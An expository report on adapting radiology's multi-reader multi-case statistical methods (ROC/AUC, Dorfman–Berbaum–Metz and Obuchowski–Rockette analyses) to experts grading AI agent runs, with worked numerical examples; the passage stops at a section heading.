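# Multi-reader multi-case studies from radiology as a model for experts grading AI agents

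## What a multi-reader study is and how agent grading resembles one

A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study is an experiment in which several people judge the same set of cases, so that researchers can compare two or more ways of examining those cases. The design is used mainly in radiology. Doctors have to interpret scans, and they disagree, so whether a new scanner beats an old one depends on the patients and doctors as well as the scanners. Regulators often require such a study before they license a new imaging device, according to *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014), a review of 51 published examples.

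Evaluating AI agents raises a similar problem. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a long task in many steps, such as browsing the web, writing code, or producing a spreadsheet. For much of this work, no automatic check can determine whether the result is good, so an expert judges the record of the run or its product. Experts differ here too, and some runs are harder to judge than others. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies radiology's MRMC analyses to experts grading agent runs, so the case for borrowing them rests on how closely the two situations match.

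### The usual design

Researchers select patients with and without the disease and scan each one with both imaging methods. Each radiologist (the "reader") then looks at every patient's images (the "case") from each method, without knowing who is ill, and rates how confident they are that the disease is present. When every reader judges every case under every method, the design is called "fully crossed". Researchers use a separate reference standard to determine who has the disease.

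Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, use a study by Carolyn Van Dyke as their running example. Five radiologists looked for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in 45 patients who had one and 69 who did not. Each radiologist read two kinds of magnetic resonance image for every patient, spin-echo and cinematic, and rated each from 1 (definitely no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection), for a total of 1,140 readings (own arithmetic).

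Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, describes a typical study as having 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and as many without it. Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, which had a median of six readers, and 47 of them were fully crossed. About half of the studies left a gap, usually of some weeks, between a reader's two readings of the same patient's images, so that the reader would forget the first.

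The comparison with agent grading depends on the reference standard, which is what a study treats as the truth. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, a recent example, used laboratory examination of tissue to determine the status of every lesion that surgeons had biopsied or removed. Lesions without a biopsy counted as benign only if they stayed stable or disappeared over at least 24 months. Some studies use weaker standards. Of the 51 in the review, only five relied on tissue examination alone, while 14 used another imaging result and 25 combined several sources. The truth in radiology studies is therefore sometimes a judgment by other doctors with better information, which weakens the case for dismissing agent grading because it has no equivalent of a biopsy.

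### An ROC curve from eight cases

Suppose one radiologist rates eight patients with one method, from 1 (surely healthy) to 5 (surely diseased). The numbers are invented.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | diseased | diseased | diseased | diseased | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| Rating | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

How good is this radiologist? It depends on where the line falls between "call the patient back" and "send the patient home". A strict line misses disease and a loose one raises false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy patients the reader correctly clears, so the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. Every possible line gives one pair of values:

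| Reader acts on ratings of | Diseased patients caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 4 or more | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 or more | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 or more | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, starting at (0, 0) and joining the points. The area under it (AUC) summarizes the reader's performance in one number. Sensitivity rises from 0.25 to 0.50 as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 0.25, which gives an area of 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094. It then jumps to 0.75 and rises to 1 as the false-alarm rate reaches 0.50, which adds 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.219. It stays at 1 for the remaining half, which adds 0.5 and brings the AUC to 0.81.

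There is a second route to the same number, and it explains what the number means. Pair each diseased patient with each healthy one, 16 pairs in all, and give a point whenever the diseased patient has the higher rating and half a point for a tie. Patient A outranks all four healthy patients (4 points). B ties with E and outranks the rest (3.5). C loses to E only (3). D loses to E, ties with F and outranks G and H (2.5). That makes 13 points out of 16, or 0.81 again. In symbols, if Y is the rating of a random diseased case and X that of a random healthy one,

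AUC = Pr(Y > X) + ½ Pr(Y = X).

A reader who guesses gets an AUC of 0.5 on average, and one who ranks every diseased patient above every healthy one gets 1. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. A colleague who rated all eight patients one step higher, on a scale with room for it, would call back more healthy people at any given cut-off but still have an AUC of 0.81. This is useful when readers differ in temperament, but AUC alone doesn't show which cut-off a reader would use in practice.

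Each reader has one AUC for each method, so Van Dyke's five readers and two methods give ten. The average AUC was higher for the spin-echo images (0.941) than for the other method (0.897).

### Why 1,140 readings are worth fewer than 1,140

A smaller invented study illustrates the problem with treating each reading as a separate piece of evidence. Four readers look at 50 diseased patients with an old and a new method. The disease is obvious in 30 patients and faint in 20. The table gives the number of patients each reader flagged.

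| Reader | Old: plain (of 30) | Old: faint (of 20) | New: plain (of 30) | New: faint (of 20) | Extra patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6 | 29 | 15 | +14 |
| 2 | 28 | 7 | 29 | 8 | +2 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 30 | 9 | +1 |
| 4 | 27 | 6 | 28 | 8 | +3 |

With their results pooled, the readers caught 136 of 200 with the old method and 156 of 200 with the new one, a rise from 68% to 78%. The textbook formula for two independent proportions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percentage points for the gain, so the new method seems better.

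But the 200 readings of each method are far from independent. With the old method, the readers flagged 91% of the plain cases and 34% of the faint ones. If one reader misses a faint case, the others probably miss it too, so a fourth opinion on that patient adds less information than a first opinion on a new patient. In the extreme case where all four readers always flagged the same people, 200 readings would carry only as much information as 50, and the standard error of the new method's detection rate would double from about 3 points to about 6.

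Readers also differ. With the old method, Reader 3 flagged 38 patients and Reader 1 only 30. Reader 1 may be stricter about what counts as disease, or less skilled, and we cannot tell which from detection counts alone. Researchers put the same patients and readers through both methods mainly because the difference between the methods is unaffected if a patient is equally hard, or a reader equally strict, under both.

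Differences in how much each reader gains do not cancel. Reader 1 made 14 of the 20 extra detections. Counted as one observation per reader, the gains are 28, 4, 2 and 6 points. Their mean is still 10, but the 95% interval now runs from about −9 to 29. Without Reader 1, the average gain would be 4 points. These results therefore don't establish that another radiologist would gain anything, and even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because all four gains come from the same 50 patients.

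Statisticians call the uneven gain test-by-reader interaction and write its variance as var(T*R). In *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, Gallas (2022) lists it for the US Food and Drug Administration alongside other sources of variance: differences in case difficulty, differences in reader skill, and the way particular readers do well or badly on particular cases because of their training and the patients they have seen before.

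How much of this a study has to account for depends on how widely its conclusion is meant to apply. A factor is "random" if the people or cases in the study stand for a larger population, and "fixed" if the conclusion applies only to them. Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases a study like Van Dyke's would need to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 with five readers. It would need 126 cases if the conclusion covers only those five radiologists, and 213 if it covers radiologists and patients in general. Generalizing to other radiologists therefore takes 87 more cases.

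### From readers to graders

The multi-reader method is closer to a way of grading than it looks, because it can compare the help readers get as well as the scanners. Gallas's list of possible comparisons includes pairs of scanners and the same image read with and without a computer aid. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* makes the second kind of comparison. Readers judged breast lesions with and without AI assistance, pathology provided the true diagnoses, and the analysis treated both readers and cases as random. With AI assistance, AUC rose modestly and reading got faster, but diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly.

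Replacing the lesion in a multi-reader study with an agent's run gives what this report calls use A, which compares two ways of grading the same episodes when the truth about each episode is available. An episode is the full record or product of one agent run, and a grader is the person who judges it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came close to use A. In that study, 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether the results of finished runs by a web-browsing agent were correct, and half of the runs had wrong answers. For half of the tasks, participants saw an ordinary display of the agent's steps, and for the other half they saw a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They were right 72.9% of the time with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, or 35 and 37 answers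 out of 48 (own arithmetic).

The design differs from radiology's in that each participant saw each task only once, under one display or the other. The analysis differs more, because the standard deviations printed beside those percentages match what one gets by treating the 48 answers per display as if they came from 48 different people (own arithmetic). Pooling the answers this way did little harm here, since Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report no meaningful effect on accuracy, but it could have misled readers if the apparent gain had been larger.

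A closer parallel comes from education. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score the same 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons in view. They planted errors among the AI's scores and used the experts' stated agreement with sound and planted scores to compute an AUC of 0.77 for spotting the bad ones. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the videos but not the experts. In radiology's terms, the cases are random and the readers fixed, so the intervals cover other videos but not other experts. With the AI's help, the experts' scores moved closer to the reference scores on nearly every dimension. But a researcher had settled those reference scores after reading the AI's commentary, so some of the improvement may reflect the AI's influence on both sets of scores. Dong and colleagues saw the problem and also checked their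 AI judge against an average of the experts' blind scores.

Use B compares two agents by what experts think of their work, often with no independent truth. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts from the relevant occupation to rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. It measures the experts' preferences, with no equivalent of a biopsy to check them against.

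Both uses look like a reader study, but the parts fall in different places.

| Radiology | Use A: two ways of grading | Use B: two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: a radiologist | Grader: an expert in the field | Grader: an expert in the field |
| Case: one patient's images | One episode, graded both ways | One task, with an episode from each agent |
| Test: an imaging method | Condition: unaided or AI-assisted, for example | Condition: the agent |
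| Reference standard: biopsy, follow-up | Hidden tests, planted defects, a checked answer | Often none |
| Figure of merit: AUC, sensitivity | AUC, share of correct verdicts | Mean rating, win rate |

Use A is more like a multi-reader study. The episode stays the same while the way of looking at it changes, as with the ultrasound images, and known flaws can provide the correct answer, as the biopsy does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, some of the code passed every visible check but broke a less apparent requirement or failed on an unusual input. The experimenters knew which code was flawed.

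In use B the condition changes the thing being judged. A patient either has a torn aorta or does not, whichever machine takes the image, but one agent may do a task well and another do it badly. AUC requires cases to be sorted into diseased and healthy, and here the equivalent sorting is either missing or different for each agent. If a trustworthy test of correctness existed, researchers could run it on both agents and skip the experts, unless they wanted to measure something the test leaves out. The same agent can also do the same task well on one run and badly on the next, so Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three graders judge each sample. The standard statistical model for a fully crossed reader study has no separate term for this variation between runs.

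### Two analyses and the price of an expert hour

In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published a method for analysing such data that breaks each reader's AUC down into a score per case and analyses those scores. Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 method analyses the AUCs themselves and allows their errors to be correlated, since the readers saw the same patients. Hillis and colleagues later showed that the two methods give the same results when based on the same choices, and improved both. The University of Iowa's *Software Background*, from the laboratory that distributes free software for both methods, recommends Obuchowski and Rockette's because its quantities are easier to interpret.

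MRMC methods are attractive for agent episodes because grading takes so much expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues report that one comparison took an expert over an hour on average. Their scheme calls for nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model over 220 tasks, which is about 2,000 hours if each comparison takes a separate hour (own arithmetic). An evaluator who uses that much expert time will want a conclusion that holds for other experts and other tasks, and will want to know beforehand whether the next hundred hours should go to a new grader or to new episodes, which is the kind of question MRMC methods were built to answer.

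Grading agents in a study the size of Van Dyke's would be difficult because, at an hour per reading, each of the five graders would need 228 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work.

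## The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz analysis: turning each reader's AUC into scores per case

Van Dyke's ten AUCs are too few to separate the variation due to patients from the variation due to radiologists. Before 1992, researchers split the cases into small batches, computed an AUC for each batch, and had readers go through at least part of the set again. Dev Chakraborty tried this in the 1980s. In *Chapter 16 DBM method background* of his online textbook, he recalls that a follow-up study produced negative variance estimates, even though a variance cannot be negative.

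Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz found a way to get a score for every case with no extra reading. They used the jackknife, a general statistical technique that recomputes a result with one observation left out at a time. It turns Van Dyke's ten AUCs into 1,140 case scores, enough for an ordinary analysis of variance. By 2008 more than 100 published studies had used the method, according to *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis* (Hillis, Berbaum and Metz, 2008). It is still used for questions close to use A. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* applied it to cardiologists reading with and without AI assistance.

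### One reader, eight cases, eight pseudovalues

Let AUC_ij be the AUC of reader j under test i, AUC_ij(k) the same reader's AUC with case k left out, and c the number of cases. The score for case k, its "pseudovalue", is

Y_ijk = c × AUC_ij − (c − 1) × AUC_ij(k).

If AUC were a plain average over cases, the first term would be the total over all cases and the second the total over all cases except k, so the difference would be case k's contribution. AUC is not a plain average, but the difference still serves as a rough measure of that contribution.

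The radiologist in the eight-patient example earned 13 of 16 points from pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, an AUC of 0.8125. The radiologist earned all four points from the pairs that include patient A. Without A, the radiologist has 9 points out of 12, or 0.75, so A's pseudovalue is 8 × 0.8125 − 7 × 0.75 = 1.25. The pairs that include patient E, the healthy patient rated 4, earned the radiologist only 1.5 points. Without E, the AUC rises to 11.5 out of 12, so E's pseudovalue is −0.21. The other pseudovalues are calculated the same way (own arithmetic).

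| Patient | Truth | Rating | Points out of 4 | AUC without this patient | Pseudovalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | diseased | 5 | 4 | 0.750 | 1.25 |
| B | diseased | 4 | 3.5 | 0.792 | 0.96 |
| C | diseased | 3 | 3 | 0.833 | 0.67 |
| D | diseased | 2 | 2.5 | 0.875 | 0.38 |
| E | healthy | 4 | 1.5 | 0.958 | −0.21 |
| F | healthy | 2 | 3.5 | 0.792 | 0.96 |
| G | healthy | 1 | 4 | 0.750 | 1.25 |
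| H | healthy | 1 | 4 | 0.750 | 1.25 |

The eight pseudovalues average exactly 0.8125. An individual pseudovalue can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not an AUC. A high one means the reader placed this case well among the others.

The pseudovalues average exactly to the reader's AUC when the AUC is computed by counting pairs, which gives the empirical AUC. Some studies instead fit a smooth curve to the ratings and take the area under it, and the pseudovalues then average to something slightly different.

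### The three-way model

The analysis treats each pseudovalue as the sum of an overall average, a test effect and several random disturbances:

Y_ijk = μ + τ_i + R_j + C_k + (τR)_ij + (τC)_ik + (RC)_jk + (τRC)_ijk + ε_ijk.

Here μ is the overall average and τ_i is the fixed effect of test i. Every other term is a normal random variable with mean zero and its own variance. A bracketed pair such as (τR) is a single interaction term, not a product. In agent grading, the terms would mean the following.

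| Term | Use A: two ways of grading the same episodes | Use B: two agents on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| τ_i | Graders do better or worse under this condition | This agent's work is better or worse |
| R_j | This grader is more accurate than most | This grader is more lenient than most |
| C_k | This episode is easy to judge | Both agents do well on this task |
| (τR)_ij | This grader gains more than others from the new way of grading | This grader has a taste for one agent's style |
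| (τC)_ik | The new way helps more on this episode | One agent suits this task, or had a lucky run |
| (RC)_jk | This grader judges this episode well either way | This grader is generous on this task, whichever agent did it |
| (τRC)_ijk and ε_ijk | Everything else, including a verdict that would differ on another day | The same |

The last two terms cannot be estimated separately unless graders judge everything twice. In *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, Chakraborty calls such repetition "very boring" for readers, and the test of τ does not need it.

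Treating R_j as random assumes that the study's readers were sampled at random from a larger population. Chakraborty thinks people take this assumption too literally, because radiologists at one hospital tend to become similar in style and skill. A study done there may find differences that a wider sample of readers would not reproduce. The same concern applies to graders who all trained on one company's rubric.

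### Building the F-test

The estimated test effect is the difference between the average scores under the two tests. To judge whether it is larger than the random terms alone would produce, analysis of variance computes a mean square for each term, which measures how much the scores vary along that term. With t tests, r readers and c cases, and a bar for an average, the mean square for tests is

MS(T) = r × c × Σ_i (Ȳ_i − Ȳ)² / (t − 1).

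The mean square for the test-by-reader interaction, MS(T*R), does the same for the amounts by which each reader's gain departs from the average gain, and MS(T*C) does it for each case's gain. MS(T*R*C) collects what remains. If σ² stands for the combined variance of the last two terms of the model, the mean squares have these expected values:

| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
| MS(T) | σ² + c × var(T*R) + r × var(T*C) + a term that is zero if the tests are equal |
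| MS(T*R) | σ² + c × var(T*R) |
| MS(T*C) | σ² + r × var(T*C) |
| MS(T*R*C) | σ² |

When the tests are equal, no single row matches the first, but adding MS(T*R) to MS(T*C) and subtracting MS(T*R*C) does. This gives the test statistic:

F = MS(T) / [MS(T*R) + MS(T*C) − MS(T*R*C)].

F should be near 1 if the tests are equal and higher if they differ. For Van Dyke's data and the empirical AUC, Chakraborty gets mean squares of 0.547 for tests, 0.063 for test by reader, 0.100 for test by case and 0.040 for the remainder. F is therefore 0.547 / (0.063 + 0.100 − 0.040) = 4.46, with a p-value of 0.0517. The 95% interval for the advantage of the spin-echo images runs from just below zero to 0.088.

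Treating a factor as fixed removes its interaction with treatment from the denominator. If the conclusion covers only Van Dyke's five radiologists, F is MS(T) / MS(T*C) = 5.5 and p is about 0.02. If it covers only her 114 patients, F is MS(T) / MS(T*R) = 8.7 and p is about 0.04 (own arithmetic). At the usual 5% threshold, the same readings therefore support claims about these radiologists with other patients and about other radiologists with these patients, but fall just short of supporting a claim about other radiologists with other patients.

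The denominator also shows where the uncertainty comes from. Multiplied by 2 / (r × c), it is the estimated variance of the difference between the tests:

2 × [var(T*R) / r + var(T*C) / c + σ² / (r × c)].

In Van Dyke's study, about 19% of this comes from some radiologists gaining more than others, 49% from patients differing in which method suits them better, and 33% from the remainder (own arithmetic, rounded).

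### What Hillis and colleagues changed

The 1992 procedure was too cautious. One cause lay in how it handled negative variance estimates. The estimate of var(T*R) is [MS(T*R) − MS(T*R*C)] / c, which can easily fall below zero by chance. The original rule dropped any interaction with an estimate of zero or less, so there were four versions of F and the data determined which one applied. In Hillis's revision, the test-by-reader term always stays and only the test-by-case contribution can drop out:

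F = MS(T) / [MS(T*R) + max(MS(T*C) − MS(T*R*C), 0)].

This seems right for grading too. A negative estimate from four graders is poor evidence that all graders gain equally, and dropping the term because of it would mean assuming that the choice of graders does not matter.

The revision also changed the denominator degrees of freedom, which express how much information stands behind the denominator and so how large F must be to count as significant. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz used an approximation that Satterthwaite published in the 1940s. Hillis replaced it with

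ddf = (t − 1)(r − 1) × {[MS(T*R) + max(MS(T*C) − MS(T*R*C), 0)] / MS(T*R)}².

For Van Dyke's data this is 4 × (0.123 / 0.063)², or about 15.3.

Hillis and colleagues tested the changes on simulated studies in which the two tests were truly equal, so a sound procedure would declare a difference 5% of the time. For the empirical AUC, the original procedure declared a difference 4.1% of the time on average over 144 simulated settings, and the fully revised one 5.3%. They also tried the new F with the old Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. The error rate was 4.6%, but the average confidence interval for a difference in AUC was about 10¹²¹ wide, probably because Satterthwaite's formula sometimes gives degrees of freedom close to zero.

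The changes can greatly affect a real study's results. Hillis and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Franken and others, in which four readers examined 100 cases to evaluate a digital workstation for reading images of newborns. Both variance estimates were negative, so the original rule divided by the remainder and gave F = 0.76 and p = 0.38, while the revised rule divided by MS(T*R) and gave F = 8.17 and p = 0.065. Neither result deserves much trust. The revised F is large because the four readers happened to agree unusually well about the difference, and four readers provide only three degrees of freedom.

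In studies that fit a smooth curve, Hillis and colleagues also shift each reader's pseudovalues so that they average to that reader's original AUC. With fitted curves, Van Dyke's data give p = 0.26 without the shift and p = 0.13 with it. Neither is near the 0.052 from the empirical AUC, so researchers should choose the figure of merit before they see the results.

### The objection to pseudovalues

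Analysis of variance assumes that the scores are independent, apart from the model terms they share. Pseudovalues violate this assumption because each one depends on the ratings of other cases. If the radiologist in the eight-patient example had rated healthy patient E as 1 instead of 4, patient C's pseudovalue would have risen from 0.67 to 1.04 and patient D's from 0.38 to 0.75, even though their own ratings stayed the same (own arithmetic).

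In *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Chakraborty accepts the criticism and reports Hillis's verdict that the method works but lacks firm statistical foundations. His own defence covers only the empirical AUC, for which he argues that a pseudovalue is a legitimate score for a single case. A little algebra shows why (own derivation):

Y_ijk = AUC_ij + [(c − 1) / (n − 1)] × (V_ijk − AUC_ij).

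Here n is the number of cases with the same truth as case k, diseased or healthy. V_ijk is the share of the opposite group that the reader ranked correctly against case k, with half credit for ties. For patient A this is 0.8125 + (7/3) × (1 − 0.8125) = 1.25, as before. The pseudovalue is therefore a stretched version of a score that does belong to the case, which is how well this reader ranked it. The dependence between cases also weakens as the study grows. In Van Dyke's study, changing one healthy patient's rating can move a diseased patient's V by at most 1/69, compared with 1/4 in the toy example.

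For the empirical AUC, then, the objection is mainly to the derivation, because the results match those of the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis under the same choices. For fitted curves and other figures of merit, the algebra above does not hold, and Chakraborty prefers the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis.

The simulations are weaker evidence than their error rates suggest. Chakraborty notes that the simulator they use dates from 1997, takes its parameter values from datasets of that time, and assumes that ratings of diseased and healthy cases have equal variance, which is untrue of most clinical data. Expert ratings of agent episodes could depart from those assumptions even further, so an error rate near 5% in radiology simulations does not guarantee the same rate when experts grade agents.

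### When the figure of merit is a mean rating

Without a reference standard, as is common in use B, the natural figure of merit is a grader's mean rating of each agent. The jackknife then has no effect. Let x_ijk be grader j's rating of agent i's work on task k, and let M_ij be that grader's mean rating over the c tasks. The ratings add up to c × M_ij. Leaving out task k removes x_ijk from the total, so the mean of the others is

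M_ij(k) = (c × M_ij − x_ijk) / (c − 1).

Putting this into the pseudovalue formula gives

Y_ijk = c × M_ij − (c − 1) × M_ij(k) = c × M_ij − (c × M_ij − x_ijk) = x_ijk.

When the measure is a mean rating, each pseudovalue is the raw rating. The Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz analysis then becomes an ordinary crossed analysis of variance on the ratings, with graders and tasks as random factors, and the objection to pseudovalues no longer applies. The same holds for the share of correct verdicts and for a win rate, which are means of ones and zeros, although normal distributions describe such data less well.

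In a small invented study, three graders rate an old and a new agent on the same four tasks, from 1 to 10. With two conditions, the calculation depends only on the gains, meaning the new agent's rating minus the old agent's.

| Grader | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
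| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

A paired t-test that treats the 12 gains as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.5 points, with p below 0.01. The crossed analysis gives MS(T) = 13.5, MS(T*R) = 2, MS(T*C) = 2.5 and MS(T*R*C) = 0.5. F is therefore 13.5 / (2 + 2.5 − 0.5) = 3.4 with 8 denominator degrees of freedom, p is about 0.10, and the interval runs from −0.4 to 3.4 (own arithmetic). The average gain is still 1.5 points, but the graders disagree about its size and it shrinks from task to task, so the study gives much weaker evidence about other graders and other tasks than the t-test implies.

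Luck in the agents' runs also affects this calculation, though it has no separate term. All three graders judge the same episode from each agent, so if the new agent had a lucky run on Task 1, all three gains for that task rise together and MS(T*C) grows. The F-test accounts for this as long as tasks are treated as random. If an evaluator treats tasks as fixed, MS(T*C) drops out of the denominator, and the conclusion covers only those particular runs.

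## The Obuchowski–Rockette analysis: modelling graders who judge the same episodes

Obuchowski and Rockette's 1995 model describes the AUCs themselves, ten in Van Dyke's study, so it needs no scores for individual cases. It accounts for the shared patients by allowing the errors in the AUCs to be correlated. Any other figure of merit can replace the AUC. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, for example, uses the method to compare sensitivity and specificity between workflows.

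### One number per reader, with linked errors

The model for reader j's AUC under test i is

AUC_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij.

The first four terms mean the same as in the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz model. The model has no terms for cases, so everything they contribute goes into the error, ε_ij.

Suppose one radiologist read many different sets of 114 patients with the same test. The average AUC over all those sets would be that radiologist's true AUC for the test, and the error is the difference between that true AUC and the AUC from the study's set. Part of the error depends on which patients the set contained. The rest comes from the radiologist's own inconsistency, since the same image might get a 3 today and a 4 next month. Hillis and Schartz explain that separating the two parts would again take repeat readings.

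Ordinary analysis of variance assumes independent errors, but the errors here are related. If the hospital happened to supply easy patients, all ten AUCs would be too high. Obuchowski and Rockette therefore allow for three covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together.

| Covariance | What the two AUCs have in common, besides the cases | What moves both errors, in agent grading |
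|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | The reader | These episodes happen to suit this grader under both conditions |
| Cov2 | The test | These episodes happen to be easy for everyone under this condition |
| Cov3 | Nothing else | These episodes happen to be easy to judge in general |

Two AUCs that share only their cases should have the most weakly correlated errors, so the model requires Cov3 to be no larger than Cov1 or Cov2, and not negative. Van Dyke's data give an error variance of 0.00080229, Cov1 = 0.00034661, Cov2 = 0.00034407 and Cov3 = 0.00023903. Dividing the covariances by the variance gives correlations of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.30.

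In use B, luck in an agent's run raises Cov2, just as it raised MS(T*C) in the pseudovalue analysis. It does not raise Cov3, because the old agent's episode comes from a separate run.

### Estimating the covariances from one set of cases

A study has only one set of patients, so researchers have to work out from that set how the AUCs would have varied over others. There are three usual ways:

- The jackknife works here without pseudovalues. If leaving out the same patients lowers Reader 1's and Reader 2's AUCs together, the two readers' errors covary.
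- The bootstrap draws a new set of 114 patients from the original 114, allowing repeats, and does this many times.
- The method of DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson uses a formula, but only for the empirical AUC. It takes the shares V from the pseudovalue algebra, which record how well the reader ranked each patient, and measures how they vary together.

For the radiologist with eight patients, the jackknife gives a standard error of 0.18 for the AUC and DeLong's formula gives 0.17 (own arithmetic).

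Ten AUCs form 45 pairs. Five pairs have the same reader, 20 have the same test, and 20 have neither in common. According to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, researchers typically estimate each pair's covariance with the readers held fixed, then average the estimates within each of these three groups. This reduces the 45 covariances to three, and the error variance is the average of the ten variances.

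### The F-test, and why a paired t-test is not enough

A simpler analysis would take each reader's gain, the AUC with one test minus the AUC with the other, and run a paired t-test on the five gains. But if the study happened to include patients who suit spin-echo images, all five gains would rise by a similar amount. The t-test would miss this shift because it estimates uncertainty from the spread between the gains, which would hardly change.

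The covariances can. Two readers' gains involve two pairs of AUCs from the same test, which add Cov2 each, and two pairs from different tests, which subtract Cov3 each. The covariance between the two gains is therefore 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3). For a single reader, the variance of the gain is 2 × [var(T*R) + var(error) − Cov1]. Averaging r gains gives a variance of

(2 / r) × [var(T*R) + var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)].

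The test statistic compares the observed difference with an estimate of this quantity:

F = MS(T) / [MS(T*R) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)].

The mean squares now come directly from the AUCs. With two tests, MS(T) is r / 2 times the squared average gain, and MS(T*R) is half the variance of the readers' gains. The second term in the denominator accounts for the variation that readers' gains share, which the t-test misses. The max guards against negative estimates that arise by chance, as in the revised Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz test.

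The denominator degrees of freedom, in Hillis's version, are

ddf = (t − 1)(r − 1) × {[MS(T*R) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)] / MS(T*R)}².

For Van Dyke's study, the published var(T*R) is 0.00020040. Hillis and Schartz give the expected value of MS(T*R) as var(T*R) + var(error) − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3, which is 0.000551 with the published components. The correction is 5 × (0.00034407 − 0.00023903) = 0.000525, so the denominator is 0.001076. The average gain before rounding is 0.0438, so MS(T) is 2.5 × 0.0438² = 0.00480. F is 4.46 on 4 × (0.001076 / 0.000551)² = 15.3 degrees of freedom (own arithmetic). This matches the pseudovalue analysis and its p-value of 0.0517.

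Nearly half of the denominator comes from the correction. The published var(T*R) equals half the variance of readers' true gains. If that estimate is right, about 95% of radiologists like these would have a true gain between 0.005 and 0.083 (own arithmetic). The study's result is just short of significance, but its best estimate is that almost every radiologist would do better with spin-echo images.

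### The same formula for mean ratings

When the figure of merit is a grader's mean rating of an agent, each covariance has a simple form. Suppose each rating follows the three-way model from the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz analysis. Averaging over c tasks leaves the terms that do not depend on the task unchanged, and these are the first four terms of the Obuchowski–Rockette model. The remaining terms make up the error:

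ε_ij = average over tasks of [C_k + (τC)_ik + (RC)_jk + remainder].

The remainder combines the three-way interaction with noise, and its variance is written here as var(T*R*C). Two errors covary through whatever terms they have in common, so

- var(error) = [var(C) + var(T*C) + var(R*C) + var(T*R*C)] / c
- Cov1 = [var(C) + var(R*C)] / c
- Cov2 = [var(C) + var(T*C)] / c
- Cov3 = var(C) / c.

It follows that Cov2 − Cov3 is var(T*C) / c, and var(error) − Cov1 is [var(T*C) + var(T*R*C)] / c. Putting both into the variance of the average gain leads back to the formula from the pseudovalue analysis, with var(T*R*C) in place of σ²:

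variance of the difference = 2 × [var(T*R) / r + var(T*C) / c + var(T*R*C) / (r × c)].

For the small study of three graders and four tasks, the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis gives the same F and degrees of freedom as the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz analysis. The graders' average gains were 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so MS(T*R) is half their variance, or 0.5. Over the four tasks, the gains of Graders 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, those of Graders 1 and 3 have 2, and those of Graders 2 and 3 have 1. Dividing the average covariance, 4/3, by four tasks and then by two gives Cov2 − Cov3 = 1/6. The denominator of F is therefore 0.5 + 3 × 1/6 = 1. MS(T) is 1.5 × 1.5² = 3.375, so F is 3.4 on 8 degrees of freedom (own arithmetic).

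According to Hillis and Schartz, the two methods are equivalent for any fully crossed study when both compute the AUC in the same way and the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis uses the jackknife for its covariances. With DeLong's formula or the bootstrap, the results differ slightly. The mean squares differ only by a factor of c, the number of cases. For Van Dyke's data, 0.000551 × 114 gives 0.063, the MS(T*R) from the pseudovalue analysis. Published studies sometimes use both names. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a dental study, describes its analysis as the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz jackknife within the Obuchowski–Rockette framework.

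### Three scopes of inference

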